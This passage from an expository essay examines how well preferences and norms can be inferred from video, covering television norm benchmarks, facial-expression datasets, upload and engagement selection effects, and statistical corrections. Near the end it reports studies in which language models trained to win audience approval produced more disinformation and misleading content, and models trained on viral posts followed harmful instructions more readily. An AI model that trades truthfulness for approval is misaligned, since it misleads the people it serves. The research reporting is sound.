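Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for followed and broken norms, usually multiplied by 100. It gives both equal weight, although broken norms are rarer.

The best model on the US clips had a macro F1 of 71.5, and a different model was best on the Chinese clips, with 64.9. A model that always answered "followed" would score 38.9 on the US clips and 45.3 on the Chinese clips. Characters follow the norm in 63.7% of the US items, so this model would have a precision of 0.637 and a recall of 1 for "followed", which gives an F1 of 0.778. Its F1 for "broken" would be 0, so its macro F1 would be 38.9. LLaVA-Next-Video, one of the seven models, scored 39.0 and 45.3, so it probably answered "followed" almost every time.

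The models were better at recognising when a character was following a norm in the US clips than in the Chinese ones. When giving reasons, they were better at citing the relevant words than the relevant looks and gestures. One model's 14-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower than its 8-billion-parameter version, so greater size did not reliably help. All of these models are small by current standards, and newer ones may do better.

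The researchers also tested one model on the transcript or the pictures alone. On the US clips, it scored 69.4 with only the transcript, almost as high as its 71.5 with both. This suggests that US scriptwriters put most of what a viewer needs into the dialogue. People in real kitchens and offices explain themselves less, so a model that does well on *Friends* might do much worse on video of them. On the Chinese clips, the model scored 42.5 with only the transcript, 61.5 with only the pictures, and 56.4 with both. Varimalla and colleagues speculate that the Chinese transcripts were worse or that Chinese speakers convey more through gesture.

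### Why a comedy is a poor record of how often people behave badly

Varimalla and colleagues defend their use of scripted television by citing sociological research that argues such television strongly reflects what people in a culture expect of one another. They add that viewers can still judge whether scripted behaviour follows a norm. But they write that humorous shows let them collect more examples of violations, because characters break norms for comic effect.

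A joke about a man who ignores an outstretched hand works only if viewers know that he ought to shake it, so the joke is good evidence that the norm exists. The other character's reaction also helps a learner locate the violation. But the scene is poor evidence of how often people ignore outstretched hands, because the writers included it for comic effect. Laughter also doesn't show how seriously people take a norm. Viewers may love a character who insults the boss every week, but an employee who did the same could be fired.

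Characters break the norm in 36.3% of the benchmark's US items and 17.1% of its Chinese items. If a learner treated these figures as a record of how people behave, it would calculate from the Boltzmann model, with two options and α = 1, that people in the United States value following a norm 0.56 more than breaking it, and people in China 1.58 more. It would conclude that Chinese people care almost three times as much about following norms.

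Comedy alone cannot explain the gap, because each country's set has three comedies and one drama. But criticism, which gives characters many chances to be rude, is the subject of 33.7% of the US items and only 7.1% of the Chinese ones. Varimalla and colleagues also note that scripted television mostly shows people behaving properly, particularly in China, which would make the gap at least partly a difference between television industries.

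Recovering the real rate of violations requires knowing how strongly writers favour them. Let k be the number of times more likely a violation is to reach the screen than an occasion when someone follows the norm. Then

real odds of a violation = odds on screen / k

The odds on screen in the US items are 0.363 / 0.637, or 0.57. If k is 1, the real rate is 36.3%. If k is 10, it is 5.4%, and if k is 50, it is 1.1%. These values of k are invented, and the true value cannot be worked out from the clips alone. It probably also varies from norm to norm, since some kinds of rudeness are funnier than others. The YouTube excerpts add another selection effect, because whoever chose two minutes from an episode probably avoided the dull parts.

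Calculating a rate also requires a count of all the occasions when the norm applied. The monitoring system in the Brazilian hospital supplied that count, but the television labels do not. They cover only the norms that the drafting model picked out, so a clip labelled as criticism may also contain polite greetings that go uncounted.

A high score on the benchmark therefore shows that a model can recognise whether someone is following a norm that a person has already named, but not that the model can estimate how often people follow the norm or would have discovered it by watching. Varimalla and colleagues used the shows only to test models, so they did not measure what a model would learn about norms from training on sitcoms.

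### Norms in unscripted video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand norms in physical situations. It uses unscripted egocentric video, filmed with a camera worn by the person doing the activity. The television benchmark deals mostly with conversation, but a household robot also needs norms about physical behaviour, such as how close to stand to somebody carrying a hot pan.

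Egocentric footage should be a better guide to how often people break norms than scripted comedy, which adds violations for laughs. But some norms are harder to learn from egocentric footage because it contains fewer violations. If everyone in the footage stands well back from a hot pan, a learner can't tell whether stepping closer would be rude, dangerous or just unusual. People wearing a camera may also behave better than usual, as hospital staff did when a colleague was in the room.

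A learner could therefore combine the two kinds of footage, using sitcoms to find out what people object to and unscripted video to estimate how often they do those things. It would still have to check that a sitcom's norms apply outside the show, since characters may walk into their friends' flats without knocking just because it is convenient for the plot.

### Posed faces are easier to read

A learner might infer from people's faces how they feel about what happens to them. A robot that hands its owner a cup of coffee could look for signs of satisfaction or distress, and a machine watching the coffee clip could do the same when the woman takes her first sip.

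Researchers and software companies often sort expressions into six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Each has a prototype, a standard pattern of muscle movements, such as raised cheeks and lip corners for happiness. People make posed expressions on instruction, for example when a researcher asks them to look angry or act out a scene. To get spontaneous expressions, researchers show people a film or give them a task likely to arouse an emotion, without telling them what face to make.

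Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, compared nine collections of posed expressions with five of spontaneous ones. They first showed 124 people a sample of 162 clips and analysed the same clips with FACET, a commercial program. The people and the program both identified about 65% of the emotions correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 34% for the hardest collection to 83% for the easiest. People were more accurate when an expression looked intense and less accurate when it looked natural.

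The researchers then ran FACET on all 3,812 videos of basic emotions in the 14 collections. Its accuracy ranged from 26% to 97%. The table compares the posed and spontaneous collections. The first two rows come from all the videos, and the last two come from people's ratings of the sample.

| | Posed | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions FACET identified correctly | 70% | 45% |
| Similarity to the prototype (higher is closer) | 50.8 | 34.3 |
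| Intensity, out of 7 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Naturalness, out of 7 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

Some of the gap in accuracy may arise because people in the spontaneous collections moved their heads more and their faces tended to fill less of the picture. But the expressions themselves evidently mattered too, since similarity to the prototype accounted for about 26% of the variation in whether FACET was right.

These errors would be a problem for a machine that looks for signs of satisfaction. In three of the spontaneous collections, FACET often misclassified surprise and fear as happiness, at rates between 50% and 91%. Krumhuber and colleagues suggest that people sometimes smile when they are surprised, afraid or disgusted. A robot that startled its owner with a kettle of boiling water might detect a nervous smile, classify it as approval and repeat the action.

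Acted expressions vary too. In GEMEP, one of the posed collections, actors perform emotional scenes. Viewers rated these expressions about as natural as the spontaneous ones, and FACET identified only 34% of the emotions, compared with 97% in each of two collections in which people produced specific expressions on instruction. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, likewise found that professional actors do not simply reproduce the stereotypes. A good drama may therefore be a better source of realistic faces than expressions posed for a researcher, and perhaps than a vlogger's exaggerated surprise at a new product.

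### How software compares with people

In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) tested FACET and seven other emotion-recognition programs on 467 posed and 470 spontaneous videos. Fourteen people watched the same videos and chose the emotion that fitted best. They were right 72% of the time, while the programs' accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%. FACET was the most accurate program. The two best programs came close to human accuracy on posed expressions, but most programs did worse on spontaneous ones.

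The comparison is not entirely fair, because the mix of emotions differed. The posed videos covered all six emotions about equally. The spontaneous ones included 196 of happiness, 13 of fear and only 3 of anger, which is too few to judge how well a program recognises spontaneous anger. The programs also date from 2020 or earlier, and current models may be more accurate.

A more basic problem is how the right answer is defined. For posed expressions, it is the emotion the researcher asked for, while for these spontaneous videos it was the emotion the makers of the collection thought they saw. A program could agree with the makers every time and still be wrong about how the people in the videos felt. A system learning preferences needs to know whether someone liked the coffee, and an onlooker's opinion is only indirect evidence of that.

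### How much a smile reveals

*A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, which found that more than 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six basic emotions do not match the prototypical expressions. Kim and colleagues also found that psychologists still rely heavily on posed faces. They counted articles in the journal *Emotion* from 2020 to 2024 that used expressions of the basic emotions, and found that 84% used posed expressions and 12% used spontaneous ones.

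The meta-analysis concluded that feelings and facial expressions have no meaningful association, but Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, read the same analyses as evidence that they do. The 75% figure doesn't settle the dispute, because an expression can fall short of the full prototype and still be more common when people feel the emotion than when they don't. A learner using Bayes' rule needs only that difference to treat the expression as evidence of the emotion.

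Suppose, with invented numbers, that people smile after 60% of the drinks they like and 20% of the drinks they don't. If a learner starts with a 50% probability that someone likes the coffee, a smile raises it to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

Now suppose a coffee roaster has paid the woman in the clip. She smiles 95% of the time if she likes the coffee and 90% of the time if she doesn't. Her smile raises the probability that she likes it only from 50% to 51%. A learner that used the figures for ordinary drinkers would still estimate 75%.

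A woman's smile in a sponsored coffee clip may be wider and easier to recognise than her smile at an unrecorded breakfast, but it is much weaker evidence that she likes the coffee. More accurate smile recognition would not fix this. The learner would need data on how often she smiles at coffee she dislikes, and a sponsor has no reason to publish those takes.

### Facial expressions in six million videos

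*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner et al., 2020) is a larger study, of 6 million videos from 144 countries that people had uploaded themselves. It looked for links between expressions and situations. For example, it examined whether people all over the world look awed at fireworks.

The researchers first had to train a neural network to label expressions. English-speaking raters in India made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips lasting one to three seconds, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. The raters watched one highlighted face in each clip and chose from 28 categories. Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that the raters received no training, examples or definitions, because the researchers wanted to capture how an average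 person would see each expression. The network learned to predict the raters' choices from facial movements. The researchers kept the 16 expressions on which it performed best, including amusement, awe, pain and triumph.

Another network identified the situation in each of 3 million phone videos from the title, description and pictures. It distinguished 653 situations, such as weddings, weight lifting and practical jokes. For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each situation. They then correlated these associations between regions. Two regions counted as similar if the same expressions tended to go with weddings in both, and likewise for the other situations.

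The associations were 70% preserved across the regions. Amusement tended to go with practical jokes, awe with fireworks, triumph with sporting events and pain with weight lifting. Neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones; Africa, for instance, resembled the Middle East more than it resembled India.

The second network might have used faces to identify the situations, for example by labelling a video as a practical joke because someone in it was laughing. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos with a network that identified situations from the accompanying text alone. The results were similar but slightly weaker. Scientific American reports that Cowen had expected them to be weaker, because text identifies situations less accurately than video does.

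### Whose judgement the network learned

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that the model could learn the raters' beliefs. All the raters came from one culture, and they had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl".

The design may have made this more likely. The raters saw each face within a video, so a stadium in the background could have encouraged them to choose "triumph". The text-only check doesn't solve this, because it only stops faces from influencing the situation labels and doesn't stop situations from influencing the face labels. Giving the network only the face limits the problem, but faces still carry clues about where people are. In *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, Cowen acknowledges that the network labelled anyone wearing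 sunglasses as proud, and that the team therefore discarded many of its outputs. A mistake that the network makes everywhere can look like a human universal. If the team had kept those outputs, for example, people all over the world might have seemed proud when they were at the beach.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, worried about racial bias, since many studies have found that people judge facial expressions differently depending on the race of the person shown. Cowen and Prasad report that the network performed consistently across demographic groups on a separate set of labelled faces. This eases the concern about differences in accuracy, but the test can't reveal a bias shared by the people who labelled both sets.

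A later study gives a good answer to one part of Barrett's objection, that all the raters came from one place. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate the expressions in 4,659 natural photographs and to rate their meaning in their own languages, using 48 emotions and mental states. The researchers then trained a network to predict these meanings for each culture while ignoring people's appearance and surroundings, and it identified 28 distinct dimensions. But the participants still had to choose from the researchers' list of categories, and the faces they made were deliberate imitations.

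Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh who reviewed the original paper before publication, told Scientific American that linking an expression to a situation doesn't reveal what the expression means, and that no expression corresponds to exactly one emotion. Cowen agreed that the study did not infer what anyone was feeling. He said the same expression at a sporting event might accompany a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

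### What people choose to upload

The study's videos also reflect people's decisions about what to film and publish. Cowen and Prasad say they chose phone uploads because these are more likely to contain natural expressions. This is a sensible precaution against professional productions, but it doesn't remove the effect of those decisions.

That decision can create an association that is weaker in everyday life. Suppose that 30% of people watching fireworks look awed, and that a video of an awed face is five times as likely to reach the internet as a video of a bored one. The share of awed faces among the uploads is then

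(0.3 × 5) / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 68%

These numbers are also invented. If people everywhere prefer to upload awed faces, every region's videos will show the same exaggerated association. Some of the 70% similarity could therefore come from shared habits of filming and uploading. These habits seem unlikely to explain all of it, because the study found distinct associations for all 16 expressions across hundreds of situations. But the two checks on the networks cannot measure how much of the similarity comes from these habits, since both used only uploaded videos.

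Cowen notes that expressions of disgust and fear are rarer in public video, and that networks trained on it are not well suited to recognising them. This is a serious gap for a machine that needs to detect when it is causing distress, because its training data would include many people enjoying events such as weddings but few people frightened in their own homes.

Uploaded faces may be better evidence of norms than of feelings. Guests at a wedding smile partly because they are happy and partly because other guests expect it, especially when someone is filming. A learner that finds smiles at weddings in every region therefore has good evidence that guests are supposed to look happy, but weaker evidence that any particular guest is happy.

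To learn about feelings, it helps to ask people what they felt. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 short videos. The viewers, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, also reported what they felt. Their expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of what they reported, although individuals differed greatly. Many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the other regions even though they represented similar experiences. A learner that judged everyone's pleasure by how broadly Americans smile could therefore misjudge how much Japanese viewers had enjoyed something. Reports from the people filmed could correct this error, but uploaded videos seldom include them.

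## What does selection for engagement teach?

A video that ten million people have watched is weaker evidence of what people want than it seems, because the person shown, the uploader, the viewers and the platform all helped to make it popular and may all have wanted different things. The difference between the person shown and the uploader is easy to overlook in the coffee clip, where the woman is both, but it is clearer in a staged prank.

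### Whose preferences does a prank reveal?

In a prank video, a man grabs a woman's handbag in a supermarket car park and sprints off. She screams and chases him. He stops, gives the bag back and points to a camera in a parked van, and she bursts out laughing. The video leaves out that she is his friend and agreed to do this for $50.

The woman in the prank video wanted the $50 or wanted to help her friend. A learner that took her behaviour literally would conclude that she finds it funny when someone grabs her bag, although she might call the police if a stranger did it. The man wanted an audience rather than her bag, and the best evidence is that he uploaded the video. The viewers clicked to see a theft and stayed to see how it ended. They may disapprove of the prank and would probably hate to be its target. The platform sells advertising, so it benefits when people keep watching, whatever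 they think of the video afterwards.

If the woman had been a stranger, her interests would have conflicted with everyone else's. In *Does YouTube's Algorithm Reward Risky Prank Content?*, Moses (2026), a former member of YouTube's trust and safety team, calls the target of such pranks "essentially a prop for algorithmic engagement". A machine that is learning how to treat people should give the most weight to what the target wants, because she is the one who loses her bag. But view counts reflect the viewers' choices, not hers.

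Even a real stranger's laughter would be doubtful evidence. YouTube bans pranks that make people believe they are in imminent danger, but according to Moses, confrontational pranks can stay up if nobody gets hurt and the prankster eventually reveals the performance. Creators therefore have a reason to publish takes where the target laughs and discard those where she stays angry.

### How ranking changes what people film

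Platforms also infer preferences from behaviour. In 2016, YouTube engineers described a model for recommending videos, which Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, summarise. It estimates the probability that a user will watch video i next as

P(i | user, situation) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u)

Here u is a list of numbers that describes the user and the situation, including what the user has watched before. The list vᵢ describes video i, and vᵢ · u is large when the two lists match well. The sum covers all candidate videos. This is the Boltzmann model again, with vᵢ · u in place of α × Q. So the platform has already assumed that people want what they watch, and a machine that learns from popular videos learns from the results of that assumption.

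Creators respond to whatever the platform measures. When YouTube rewarded clicks, they used misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails, so in 2012 the company switched to watch time. Habib and Nithyanand argue that watch time has a similar flaw, because it rewards videos that provoke strong emotions. Moses describes prank creators moving from walkie-talkie jokes to fake thefts and kidnappings because viewers get bored with the same stunt. Moses is a former insider giving an opinion, and doesn't measure how quickly pranks have escalated.

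Even a slight advantage in the ranking can have a large effect if creators copy what succeeds. Suppose that 1% of uploads show someone provoking a stranger, and that these videos get twice as many views as others. They will then receive about 2% of all views. Now suppose that each month, creators make provocation as large a share of their uploads as it had of the previous month's views. The odds that an upload shows provocation double every month:

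odds after n months = (1/99) × 2ⁿ

After five months the odds are 32/99, so 24% of uploads show provocation, and those uploads get 39% of the views. These numbers are invented, and real creators would not adapt so completely, but the example shows why a learner can't correct for popularity just by adjusting for the current ranking. A researcher who knew that provocation doubles a video's views could work back from 39% of views to 24% of uploads, but not to the original 1%.

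### Do recommendations push people towards extremes?

Habib and Nithyanand tested how YouTube responds to users who prefer emotional videos. They created 560 sock puppets, which are accounts that a program operates as if it were a person. Each account started from a video about news, fitness or gaming, or from a random one. At each of about 100 steps, the program read the transcripts of the videos YouTube recommended next and watched the one that best fitted the account's assigned preference. An account that preferred anger, for example, chose the video whose transcript had the most anger-related language. Control accounts chose at random.

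Recommendations to anger-seeking accounts scored 90% to 271% higher for anger than recommendations to control accounts, depending on the starting topic. Recommendations to accounts that preferred positive videos scored only 4% to 49% higher for positivity. For comparison, recommendations to accounts that preferred transcripts with a high proportion of the letter h scored 20% to 32% higher on that measure, although only one of the four differences was statistically significant.

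Anyone who has just watched an angry video is likely to get related recommendations, so these figures do not establish that YouTube had learned the accounts' tastes. Habib and Nithyanand checked this by requesting recommendations for the same videos without signing in. The signed-in accounts' recommendations scored 6% to 9% lower for anger than the signed-out ones, so the accounts' history of angry videos had not made their recommendations angrier.

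The researchers also collected recommendations for one set of videos that was the same for every account. For the news videos in this set, the anger-seeking accounts' recommendations scored 14% higher for anger than the control accounts' did. For gaming and random videos, the differences were 6% and 7%, which could be due to chance. The much larger increases in the main test therefore came mostly from what the accounts had just chosen to watch.

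Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an audit of YouTube in which users did not choose which recommendations to follow. In autumn 2020, researchers asked 527 real users to install a browser extension that recorded their recommendations. Each user started from one of 25 videos and followed a fixed rule for 20 steps, such as always clicking the third recommendation. The researchers then used a model to estimate how liberal or conservative each recommended video was.

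By the end, liberals were getting very slightly more liberal videos and conservatives very slightly more conservative ones. Only 14 users (about 3%) got recommendations that were both extreme and narrow. There was a larger, though still modest, shift towards conservative videos among all users.

One audit measured anger and the other political leaning, but their results are compatible. YouTube offered much more anger to accounts that always picked the angriest video, and did little to push people who were not allowed to pick. Real users fall somewhere between these two groups.

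The small effects are reassuring about individual viewers, but less so about training data. Brookings estimates that recommendations account for around 70% of views on YouTube. When researchers exclude videos with few views, as Miech and colleagues did for HowTo100M, they keep the videos that viewers and the ranking software selected together. Which of the two was more responsible makes little difference to what a model learns from those videos.

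Some video views involve hardly any choice. On YouTube Shorts, people swipe through a feed of brief videos. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, opened 1,000 Shorts in fresh browser sessions without logging in, and scrolled ten recommendations deep. The recommendations drifted away from the starting topic, especially when that topic was the territorial disputes in the South China Sea. If someone picks the first video and the feed supplies the next ten, those ten views are weak evidence of what that person wanted.

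### Watching more than one wants to

People may also choose to watch something and wish they had not. Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured a similar gap on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 users, the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

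The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. Users wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less (0.18 standard deviations). Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a learner that relied on time spent would have concluded that users preferred the ranked political tweets, when users said they preferred the recent ones.

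Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user had said they wanted. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore reveals different preferences, but not necessarily ones that a machine should act on. The pool was small, and Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of it, so users may have had few polite tweets from their opponents to choose from.

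*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how such a gap could arise even if a platform's only goal were its users' happiness. In its example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

In their model, a viewer has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. Each video is worth v to the thoughtful side on average, but costs it W, the value of whatever else the viewer could have been doing. After each video, the thoughtful side wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, the viewer leaves unless the impulsive side wants another video, which happens with probability p each time. The expected number of videos watched, T, and the expected net benefit to the thoughtful side, S, are

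T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos the viewer wanted and the second covers the ones watched on impulse.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1. On a science channel, q is 9/10 and p is 0, so the average session lasts ten videos and its net benefit is 10. On a prank channel, q is 5/6 and p is 4/5. On average, the viewer wants six videos and watches another four on impulse, so the session again lasts ten videos, but its net benefit is only 6 − 4 = 2. A platform can't tell these channels apart by session length.

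If the prank channel becomes harder to stop watching and p rises to 6/7, the average session grows to 12 videos and the benefit falls to 0. If p rose any higher, the viewer's thoughtful side would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the value that maximises viewing time always leaves the viewer with no net benefit.

Changes that make a video harder to turn off may also make it more worthwhile, in which case viewing time and benefit rise together up to a point. But a learner that uses the Boltzmann model will have trouble recognising when a compelling video is bad for people, because the model treats mistakes as random. If people choose an option again and again, the learner will tend to infer that they value it.

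### Which values do influencers' videos express?

If popular videos teach a machine about values, it matters which values they contain. *The Value of Nothing* (Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva et al., 2025) examines 885 TikTok videos by 91 influencers who target children and adolescents. It uses Schwartz's theory of personal values, which distinguishes 19 broad goals, such as achievement, humility, tradition and caring for others. Two annotators judged whether each video endorsed each value, contradicted it or did neither, and a third settled disagreements. The videos received 2,933 labels, about 3.3 each.

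One of the models they tested labelled every video as endorsing achievement and was right 36% of the time, so about 36% of the videos endorsed achievement. By the same reasoning, about 21% endorsed caring for people close to oneself. Only 7% endorsed humility, while 24% contradicted it. A learner that treated these videos as a fair sample of people would infer that hardly anyone values humility. However, the researchers did not code any unpopular videos, so the study can't establish whether selection for engagement caused the imbalance.

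It is also unclear whose values the labels describe. In one video, an influencer who has never played tennis tries to return 50 serves from a professional and misses nearly all of them. The annotators recorded that the video endorses achievement and contradicts "face", the value of protecting one's public image. But the influencer chose to publish the failures, probably because they were funny and viewers would like them. The influencer looks humiliated in the video but may be protecting their public image by uploading it.

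The best system for identifying the values was Gemini 1.5 Pro when it turned each video into a written script and then labelled the script. Its F1 score, averaged with more weight on common values, was 0.45, compared with 0.40 when it labelled the videos directly. It did better on endorsed values (0.48) than on contradicted ones (0.36). Newer models may do better on both, but contradictions are hard even for trained annotators because they are often ironic. A learner that misses contradictions could detect the excitement in a prank video but overlook the disrespect.

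### Does popular material change a trained model?

A direct test would be to train two copies of a video model, one on popular clips and one on obscure clips with the same subjects and lengths, and compare what each inferred about people's preferences. Baker and colleagues trained a Minecraft agent on uploaded videos but did not make this comparison. Two experiments on text come closer to parts of this test.

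Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, gave four small language models further training on Twitter posts. In their main comparison, the "junk" posts had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies and fewer than 30 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The control posts had no engagement and more than 100 tokens. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. All the models then received the same short training in following instructions.

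The table gives the results for one model, Llama 3 8B, on scales from 0 to 100. The psychopathy score comes from multiple-choice questions about how to act in everyday situations.

| | Original model | After control posts | After viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions answered correctly | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Understanding of long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
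| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

Training on posts that nobody liked also made the model worse, so the effect of the viral posts is the difference between the last two columns, which is 14.9 points for science questions. Across the four models, Xing and colleagues report declines in reasoning, long-text understanding and safety, with effect sizes above 0.3 in units similar to standard deviations.

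The viral posts were also much shorter than the control posts, which could explain some of the damage. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, accuracy on the science questions was 16.6 points lower with popular posts than with ignored ones. When they selected by length alone, it was 10 points lower with short posts. For harmful instructions, selecting by length raised the risk by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popularity. Popularity therefore seems to have a separate effect on reasoning, although popular posts may differ from ignored ones in their subjects and authors.

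Further training on 50,000 instruction-following examples did not fully undo the damage, and the model's accuracy on the science questions remained 17.3 points below the original. Most of its errors involved skipping steps in its reasoning, which is plausible for a model trained on thousands of very short posts. A video model trained on fast-cut clips might similarly learn to skip steps in a task, but Xing and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other platforms or kinds of data.

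Of these measures, the personality scores are the closest to values, but they are also the least consistent. The psychopathy score was 75.7 after training on viral posts alone but 29.4 after training on an equal mixture of viral and control posts, lower than after control posts alone. None of the tests included questions about what people want.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, put models in the uploader's position instead. They trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Another language model played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose a version, and El and Zou trained the first model on the one the majority preferred. A variant that also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version was usually more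 effective.

After this fuller training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one post, the model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the original news article gave the toll as at least 78. Llama's posts also beat the untrained model's, in 52.4% of comparisons, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training for approval evidently doesn't always make a model less truthful. Most other measures of harmful content rose, though some rose very little. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading, for example, rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

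Real people judged only Llama's sales pitches, and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The other results depend on how well a language model imitates an audience. El and Zou also measured harm by comparing the trained models with untrained ones. This is a weakness because training can change a model even when it doesn't reward approval, as it did in Xing and colleagues' control group, where the training posts had no likes. Training another copy on the versions the audience rejected would have shown how much of the harm came from seeking approval.

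## How wrong can the inferred preferences be, and can the bias be corrected?

Ramachandran and Amir's formula assumes that what a demonstration shows has no effect on whether it reaches the learner. If the learner had the probability that people would publish a video of each kind of morning, it could include that probability in the formula and undo the effect of selection.

### Adding the chance of being published

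Suppose that a group of uploaders share a reward function R, and that a learner sees their published clips but not how many mornings they left out. Let u(D) be the probability that they publish a morning on which D happens. Among the published clips, the probability of D is then

P(D | R, published) = P(D | R) × u(D) / U(R)

Here U(R) is the share of all mornings that people with reward function R publish, calculated by summing P(D′ | R) × u(D′) over everything D′ that could have happened. The learner uses P(D | R) × u(D) / U(R) in Bayes' rule in place of P(D | R). For any given clip, u(D) doesn't depend on R, so it cancels out when the learner compares reward functions. Only the division by U(R) changes the result, by lowering the weight of reward functions under which people would have had many mornings worth publishing anyway.

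In an invented example, kitchens are tidy on 30% of mornings, and people upload videos of tidy mornings with probability 0.5 and messy ones with probability 0.05. Out of 1,000 mornings, they upload 150 of the 300 tidy ones and 35 of the 700 messy ones. So 150 of the 185 uploaded videos, or about 81%, show a tidy kitchen.

A learner given the upload rates can calculate the true rate of tidy mornings. Dividing 150 by 0.5 gives 300 tidy mornings, and dividing 35 by 0.05 gives 700 messy ones, so the true rate is 30%. The ratio of the two upload rates alone is enough to recover this percentage.

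The learner can't recover the true rate of tidy mornings just from the fact that 81% of published mornings are tidy. The table shows three upload ratios that fit the clips equally well. The last column applies the Boltzmann model, with two options and α = 1, to each true rate.

| How many times likelier people are to upload a tidy morning | True share of tidy mornings | Inferred value of tidy over messy |
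|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | +1.46 |
| 10 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 100 | 4% | −3.15 |

Finding the ratio requires counting the mornings that nobody published. A platform records how often it recommended each clip, but it has no data on mornings that nobody filmed.

Even the true frequency of tidy kitchens can mislead a learner about preferences, because people also leave kitchens messy to avoid the effort of tidying. Correcting the frequency from 81% to 30% reverses the learner's conclusion, from people preferring tidy kitchens to people preferring messy ones, but the new conclusion may be wrong. If the effort has a disutility of 2 units, then a tidy kitchen is itself worth 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 units more to people than a messy one, and they would be glad to have a robot tidy up. A robot that corrected for publication but not for effort would leave the mess alone.

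### Why more video of the same kind does not help

The usual margin of error around the 81% is about 6 percentage points either way with 185 clips and about 0.2 points with 185,000. The true rate of 30% is far outside both ranges, so adding clips only narrows the margin around the wrong answer.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, which could be checked against official records. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points by May 2021. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points.

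Bradley and colleagues split the error of any such average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the population size and n is the number of people or events in the sample. σ is the standard deviation of whatever the survey measures, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and ending up in the data. In a random sample, ρ is very close to 0. In the kitchen example, where N is 1,000 and n is 185, ρ is 0.53, and the three factors multiply to the observed error of 51 points. Collecting a thousand times as many clips from a thousand times as many mornings leaves all three factors unchanged, so the error stays the same.

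The same formula gives the size of the random sample that would have been equally accurate. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, it was fewer than 10 people. For the invented kitchens, it is less than one observation, so looking into one kitchen on a random morning and guessing 100% or 0% accordingly would give a smaller squared error, on average, than watching every published clip.

A biased source can misstate changes as well as levels. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the trend. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes a similar bias in India, where vaccination estimates from a survey with a median of 25,000 responses were off by 37% on average, compared with 14% for a designed survey of about 2,700.

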